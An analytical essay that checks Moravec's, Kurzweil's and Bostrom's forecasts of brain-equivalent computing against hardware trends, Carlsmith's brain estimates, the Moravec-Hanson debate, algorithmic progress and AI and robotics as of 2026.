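A $1,000 computer with 100 MIPS in 1999 needed 20 doublings to reach the 10^14 ops in Moravec's forecast. The RTX 5090 reached that level 26 years later, which works out to one doubling every 16 months. This is faster than any trend measured for graphics chips, because the comparison starts with an ordinary computer and ends with a graphics chip. At 18 months per doubling, the 1999 computer would have reached 2.5 × 10^9 ops by 2006. Running Epoch AI's trend for graphics chips backwards from the RTX 5090 gives about 5 × 10^11 for the same year. That is 200 times as much, or more than eleven years of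 progress at Moravec's rate.

That jump is overstated, because it compares the measured speed of ordinary processors with the peak speed of graphics chips. The chips also reach such speeds only on work that splits into thousands of identical calculations, as neural networks and image processing do. Kurzweil had counted on a gain of 32 to 100 times from specialised hardware, so he was roughly right about the jump. His forecast failed because he also expected speed to keep doubling every year.

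Moravec's earlier forecast, 10^13 ops for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030, looks far too cautious by the same measure. That sum is about $27,000 in 2025 money. On Epoch AI's trend, it would have bought enough graphics cards for 10^13 ops by about 2007, though they would not have counted as a personal computer.

### Better chips and larger budgets

The speed of the fastest supercomputers can grow faster than computing gets cheaper, because their owners can also spend more. From BlueGene/L in 2005 to Summit in 2018, the top Linpack score doubled every 16 months. From Summit to LineShine in 2026, it doubled every 23 months. In November 2026, TOP500 reported that the ten leading systems had not changed since June and that 27 new machines had entered the list, by far the fewest ever.

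Two machines allow a rough check on growth at the fixed budget that Bostrom preferred. In the late 1990s the US government ordered a machine capable of 3 × 10^12 ops for $94 million, or about $150 million in 2020 money. Japan's Fugaku reached 4 × 10^17 ops for about $1 billion, by Carlsmith's figures. Speed had doubled 17 times, and fewer than three of those doublings came from the larger budget. The remaining 14 took about 19 months each, only slightly longer than Bostrom's slower rate. Fugaku's price includes the cost of developing its technology, so this calculation may understate the progress.

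The machines that companies build for AI are a different case. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the leading machines' speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that speed per dollar grew only about 32 per cent a year, doubling every two and a half years. Higher spending therefore accounted for about seven of every ten doublings in speed.

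In March 2025 the largest of these machines, xAI's Colossus, had hardware worth about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If the trends continue, the largest machine in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. This growth depends far more on investors than on chip makers, so it could stop abruptly.

The largest machines now far exceed every estimate of the brain's computing power that the forecasters used. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) rates the biggest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, as equivalent to 1.5 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the whole data centre can do roughly 1.5 × 10^21, or 15,000 times Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17. Bostrom had expected AI researchers to lag behind the best government supercomputers, but by 2026 AI companies owned the larger machines.

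### Later estimates of the brain

These comparisons would mean little if neuroscientists had since shown that the brain does far more computing than Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil thought. The most thorough later review is Joseph Carlsmith's, for which he consulted more than thirty experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), compares four methods: counting the brain's signals, scaling up from a part whose function is known, applying physical limits on energy, and measuring how fast the brain moves information.

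He gives most weight to counting signals. At the low firing rates he assumes, 10^13 to 10^15 signals reach synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal, and 100 to a million operations per second to compute whether each neuron fires. Both calculations give his range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, and that the brain's other signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, is mostly too slow or imprecise to add much.

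Carlsmith's evidence on the retina is less favorable to Moravec's estimate. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict how the cells that feed the optic nerve will fire, and Carlsmith estimates that running such networks for a whole retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 ops, compared with Moravec's figure of 10^9. Scaling the networks up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 ops, while the same multipliers give 10^12 to 10^15 for Moravec's retina figure. But nobody has shown that the retina's work needs networks this large. Carlsmith is very unsure of the numbers and takes them as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

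He also applied Moravec's approach to the visual cortex, using a program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The program needs about 10^10 ops to classify ten images a second. In his middle case, he assumes that people use one per cent of their visual cortex for this task, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, and that a program as good as a person would need 100 times the computation, or 10^12 ops. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 ops. Under his other assumptions, the result ranges from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 ops, and he calls the inputs "very made-up".

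The estimates based on communication also disagree. AI Impacts compared signals crossing synapses with the steps a supercomputer takes when searching a network of links, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 ops. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain moves information no faster than a single NVIDIA V100, a chip that costs about $10,000 and performs up to 10^14 ops. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation.

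Carlsmith's best guess is that matching the brain takes 10^15 ops, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. He estimates how much would be enough rather than the minimum needed, so a cleverly designed program might need less than any of these figures. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

Carlsmith's review did not change the estimated requirement much, since Moravec's 10^14, Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 and Bostrom's 10^17 all lie within its main range. If the requirement is 10^15, a $2,000 card already meets it in 4-bit arithmetic but falls short by a factor of 2.4 in 16-bit.

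Uncertainty about the brain's computing power now has a larger effect on the forecast dates, because computing improves more slowly than the forecasters assumed. At the rate Epoch AI measured for 2006 to 2021, a thousandfold error shifts the date by 25 years instead of Kurzweil's nine, and the difference between the two ends of Carlsmith's main range shifts it by 33.

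## Whether faster hardware was enough to produce AI

Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, but nobody had a program that could make one think like a person. The forecasters could turn a date for hardware into a date for AI only by assuming that hardware was what AI lacked. Moravec argued for this assumption directly, while Bostrom treated software as a separate problem. Several of their readers thought computing power was only a small part of what was missing.

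### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec wrote in 1998 that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but that a typical AI program kept running at about 1 MIPS. AI researchers had used the progress to buy cheaper machines. In the early 1980s many groups bought a Vax for $100,000. A few years later individual researchers had $10,000 Sun workstations, and by 1990 a low-end personal computer delivered the same 1 MIPS for $1,000.

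After that there was little money left to save on computers, so AI programs finally got faster ones. They had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, slightly more than doubling each year. Moravec linked this to a run of successes. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on rules that people had written for the shapes of letters, but at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP solved an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so at 1 MIPS it would have needed almost five years.

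He compared this with chess, which never went through the freeze because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. The best program's rating rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. This is reasonable evidence that slow computers had held the other fields back.

But chess programs also improved because programmers had better ideas, as Moravec acknowledged. In 2013 Katja Grace tried to separate the two causes for chess, Go and three other kinds of computing problem. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she found that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, or a third to a half of all the progress. She considered these figures optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems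 on which progress is fast.

### Hanson's two objections

Hanson asked whether AI progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to anyone in the field. His remark about firing most researchers applied if it depended on the typical machine. If it depended on the fastest, the 1-MIPS average was irrelevant, and Moravec would have to find out how fast the best machines had been. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

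During a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec fitted his robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors in half a dozen different ways. The program repeatedly had to line up two separate grids, and the processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He reported that other users had the same experience and that the machines in AI laboratories got very little use.

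Moravec calculated that firing people and giving all the equipment to one per cent of the sites would multiply each remaining site's computing power by 100, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress at a doubling a year. But he thought the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic this would still speed up progress. Even with a tenth of the money, the remaining sites would have ten times their old computing power, a gain of just over three years.

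Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they seemed to need too much computing. They preferred problems where programs seemed to fail because they lacked knowledge, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to help with those problems.

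Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to copy only conscious reasoning. He argued that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether hardware would also set the pace for acquiring that knowledge. Moravec was sure that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received 10^14 ops overnight. Since 10^14 ops was his own estimate for the brain, he was conceding that brain-equivalent hardware would not be enough by itself. He still thought computing power was the limit "under current circumstances".

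Hanson was right that the examples were a biased sample, but the two kinds of problem turned out to be less separate than he suggested. Language models learn facts and a good deal of common sense by training on enormous amounts of text, so developers can use computing power to give a program knowledge, provided that somebody has already written it down.

### A model without a production function

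A few days later Moravec quantified his intuition by imagining 1,000 AI researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a computer that costs another $100,000 a year. He assumed that the computers start at 100 MIPS, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. The computers start out a million times too slow, and closing that gap takes 20 doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. He then reduced the number of researchers and divided the same equipment budget among those who remained.

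| Researchers | Computing power for each | AI arrives in year | Total years of research work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 × | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 × | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 × | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 × | 14 | 140 |

The forecast dates depend only on the hardware. Moravec left out the salaries saved by firing people, which would have doubled the computing power available to the last ten researchers and brought the date forward by another year.

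The last column, which Moravec did not calculate, shows the problem with firing researchers. The ten who remained would have to discover in 140 years of work what the full staff discovers in 20,000. Moravec did not believe they could, because he thought that many contributions to the field were a matter of luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

Hanson called this the start of a model. It still needed a production function, a formula that gives the rate of successful experiments for any combination of researchers and computing power. With that and the number of experiments required, one could work out the best plan. He added that if output always rose in proportion to staff, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

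Researchers now use such functions. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

In Moravec's scenarios, total computing power stays the same while the number of researchers falls. By this formula, progress would slow to 68 per cent of its original speed with 500 researchers, 32 per cent with 125 and 8 per cent with ten. The best split of a fixed budget would be 55 per cent for staff and 45 per cent for computers, close to the even split Moravec started from. The exponents describe an AI company in 2026 and may not suit the laboratories of 1998. The formula also omits Moravec's assumption that a human-level program cannot run at all until machines are fast enough. But it is a sensible answer to Hanson's challenge, because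 labour and computing power are each worth less without the other.

### The Fifth Generation and the twenty-million-dollar machine

Wlodzislaw Duch was surprised that Moravec emphasized speed so much. In the same peer commentary, he recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform but had produced little. He thought AI's classic problems were how to represent complex knowledge, how to represent time and space, and how much a mind depends on having a body. Speed was necessary, in his view, but so was the right structure, which was fairly simple for chess, more complex for Go and more complex still for everyday thinking.

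Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a person's, while the computers used in AI research had been a hundred million times too weak. This shows that too little computing power can make intelligence impossible, but Duch had already agreed that speed was necessary. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, later supported Duch's view. It used far more computing power than earlier Go programs, but it also had a different structure, in which neural networks learned to judge positions and suggest moves.

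David Villa asked why someone shouldn't buy a supercomputer for AI right away. Moravec had said that a twenty-million-dollar machine was too valuable to use for imitating one person. Villa thought the machine would be worth the money just to settle whether human-level AI was possible, since governments spent far more on testing theories in particle physics. He added that if a twenty-million-dollar machine came close to human intelligence, one costing thirty or forty million might exceed it and could then design cheaper machines.

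Moravec thought a project to reach AI sooner would cost hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed in it. He compared AI to atomic physics before the Second World War, which attracted little interest until the atomic bomb. Waiting was also cheaper, because with computing power doubling every year, a tenfold larger budget gains only 3.3 years. He was therefore content to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

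That was sensible at the growth rate he assumed, but growth slowed. At the rate Epoch AI measured for graphics chips between 2006 and 2021, a project with ten times the budget gets computing power about eight years sooner. Companies eventually did what Villa had proposed, with machines costing billions. Moravec had also allowed for this, suggesting that Microsoft or another company might greatly increase its researchers' computing power, and that competition would find the right balance between "faster typewriters and more monkeys". He expected the money to come from a market for useful robots, but it came mostly from software.

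### Lanier's slow laptop

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that faster hardware was making programmers complacent. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he argued that before computers could design their own successors, somebody would have to write the software that began the process, and that people had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to do so.

Lanier's essay, published by Edge, describes a "reverse Moore's Law" in which software gets slower and more bloated as hardware improves. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. Although his new laptop was far faster, it needed all night. One cause was that disk capacity had grown more quickly than the speed of the connection to the disk. Doubling the size of a problem also usually makes it take much more than twice as long to solve. Large programs also accumulate old code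 whose parts do not quite fit together.

In his reply on Edge, Kurzweil invited Lanier to try getting work done on a fifteen-year-old computer. He also denied that complex software had to be fragile, citing programs that land aircraft. He expected researchers to create the software of intelligence by copying the brain's methods.

In *The Singularity*, a talk from about the same time, Kurzweil agreed that without the right software a powerful computer would be just "an extremely fast calculator". But he argued that the brain's design was manageable. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes and is so repetitive that he thought it could be compressed to 23 million, smaller than Microsoft Word. The genome lays out the brain roughly, with a lot of randomness, and experience shapes the rest.

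This argument limits how long the initial design has to be, but not how hard it is to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it. Kurzweil was still right that a short design plus learning could be enough. Without reverse-engineering the brain, programmers write a fairly short program to train a language model, and training sets the model's billions of connection strengths.

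Lanier was right about the mathematics. Developers have found that a network with twice as many connections should also train on twice as much text, which takes four times the computation. By that rule, ten million times as much computation allows a network only about 3,000 times as large. But his complaint that software is fragile and "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics" applied to programs that people write line by line, while the method that worked was statistical.

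### Running a brain and training one

The forecasters compared the brain's computing power with the computation needed to run a finished AI, but training one takes far more. Moravec knew this. He expected manufacturers to use large computers, perhaps supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, to work through huge sets of examples, and then to copy the results into any number of robots. His dates did not account for this training, because they were for the cheap machine that would run the AI.

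The computation needed for training can be roughly estimated from how much a brain performs by the age of thirty. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^23 operations in that time, and one that performs 10^17 per second performs about 10^26.

A computer that only just matches the brain would need the same thirty years. BlueGene/L passed the lower estimate in June 2005 and would have taken 23 years to complete 10^23 operations. Summit passed the upper estimate in 2018 and would have taken 26 years to complete 10^26. To finish in about four months, a computer has to be 100 times as fast as the brain, which requires 6.6 more doublings, or another ten years at 18 months each. A factory computer with Moravec's factor of 1,000 would finish in 11 days.

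Even if Moravec and Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power correctly, the machines that met their estimates were too slow to train an AI in a reasonable time. This helps explain why 2005 passed without a breakthrough.

Developers have since reached both totals. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. It wrote fluent text but was well short of human-level AI, so the lower estimate of a lifetime's computation was not enough with the methods of the time. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. According to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this figure includes the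 later stages of training, and the largest models may have exceeded it.

Most of these models thus used less computation than a brain performs in thirty years, by Bostrom's upper estimate. By Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 operations per second, 10^26 operations would be about a hundred thirty-year lifetimes. The match is closer than there was reason to expect, but it doesn't show that the models learn as people do. They read far more text than a person could in a lifetime. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has already designed, through up to 10^18 survival experiments by Moravec's estimate. AI developers have to run their own experiments, and neither 10^23 nor 10^26 includes the computation for those.

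### How much came from better algorithms

In the same post, Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capability, though he calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish says only that a large part of the recent gains came from algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Other researchers have tried to measure how much algorithms and computing each contributed.

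*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the computation used for training grew ten-millionfold. In orders of magnitude, algorithms contributed 4.3 and computation seven, so algorithms account for a little under 40 per cent of the combined gain. One critic thinks the 22,000 figure may be ten times too high, which would reduce the share to about a third.

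A later estimate of algorithms' share of the progress is higher. Developers' tests soon become too easy, so models from different years are rarely scored on the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They assigned each model an ability and each test a difficulty, on a single scale, choosing the values that best predicted the scores. They could then compare models that had no tests in common, and they estimated that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Training computation for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Together, these rates imply that algorithms account for about 56 per cent of the progress.

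Estimates for language models therefore range from a third to somewhat more than half, close to what Grace found for chess and the other older problems.

Some of the gains came after the main stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's general index of ability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This also uses computation, so better methods explain only part of the improvement.

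More fundamentally, the two contributions are hard to separate because much of the gain in efficiency depended on larger training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main inventions one by one on small networks, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, far below 22,000-fold. Most of the rest appeared only in larger training runs. The most important invention was the transformer, a network design from 2017 that processes a whole passage at once, while the older LSTM design reads it in sequence. In their experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest standard, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured in orders of magnitude, to the transformer and to a better balance between the size of a network and the amount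 of text it trains on.

These results bear on an old argument between McCarthy and Moravec. McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for AI, and Moravec disagreed. At 1 MIPS, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about three trillion years. This does not refute McCarthy, because somebody may yet find a program that needs vastly less computation, but fifty years of research have not produced one. The methods that did work would have shown little advantage on 1970s computers, and nobody could have used those machines to discover how well they worked at scale. Moravec's 1976 claim that fast hardware speeds up the search for the right program has held up well.

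Most of the increase in training computation, however, came from sources other than Moore's law. A ten-millionfold increase is 23 doublings. At the rate AI researchers' chips were improving, computing per dollar doubled only about five times between 2012 and 2023. Most of the other 18 doublings came from bigger budgets, along with longer training runs and shorter number formats. Someone who had extrapolated only the price of computing would have expected models like those of 2023 to arrive decades later than they did.

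### Theorems before housework

By late 2026, AI systems could hold a conversation on almost any subject and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

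AI systems had also begun to speed up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes abilities that are also becoming harder to measure. METR attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because the company would also have expanded its research computing to use the extra labour.

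Robots are well behind Moravec's schedule. In April 1998 he expected them to move and perceive as well as a lizard by 2010, and he later predicted that they would be able to do many kinds of chores by 2020. Neither kind of robot was on general sale in the year he gave for it. In 2026 robots vacuum floors and, in some cities, drive taxis, but no mass-market robot reliably does a broad range of housework.

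A lack of computing power cannot be the main reason robots are still poor at housework. A $2,000 graphics card from 2025 can do 20,000 times as many operations per second as Moravec thought a robot would need to match a lizard, and 20 times as many as he thought it would need to match a monkey. He had accepted that his theory would be in trouble if robots with enough computing power didn't have an animal's skills, and their performance at housework suggests that they still lack them.

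Moravec had also expected abstract reasoning to come last, but it came first, in programs without bodies. A comparison in his 1998 paper fits the outcome better. It likened growing computer power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Computers could indeed prove theorems before they could do housework, but they could hold conversations much sooner than the comparison would suggest.

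The most likely explanation for the robots' delay is the one Hanson raised, a shortage of knowledge. Language models could learn from text that people had been putting on the internet for decades, but nobody had recorded how it feels to fold a shirt or pick up a wet glass. Robot developers have to collect such data themselves or generate it in simulations, and faster chips help only with the simulations.
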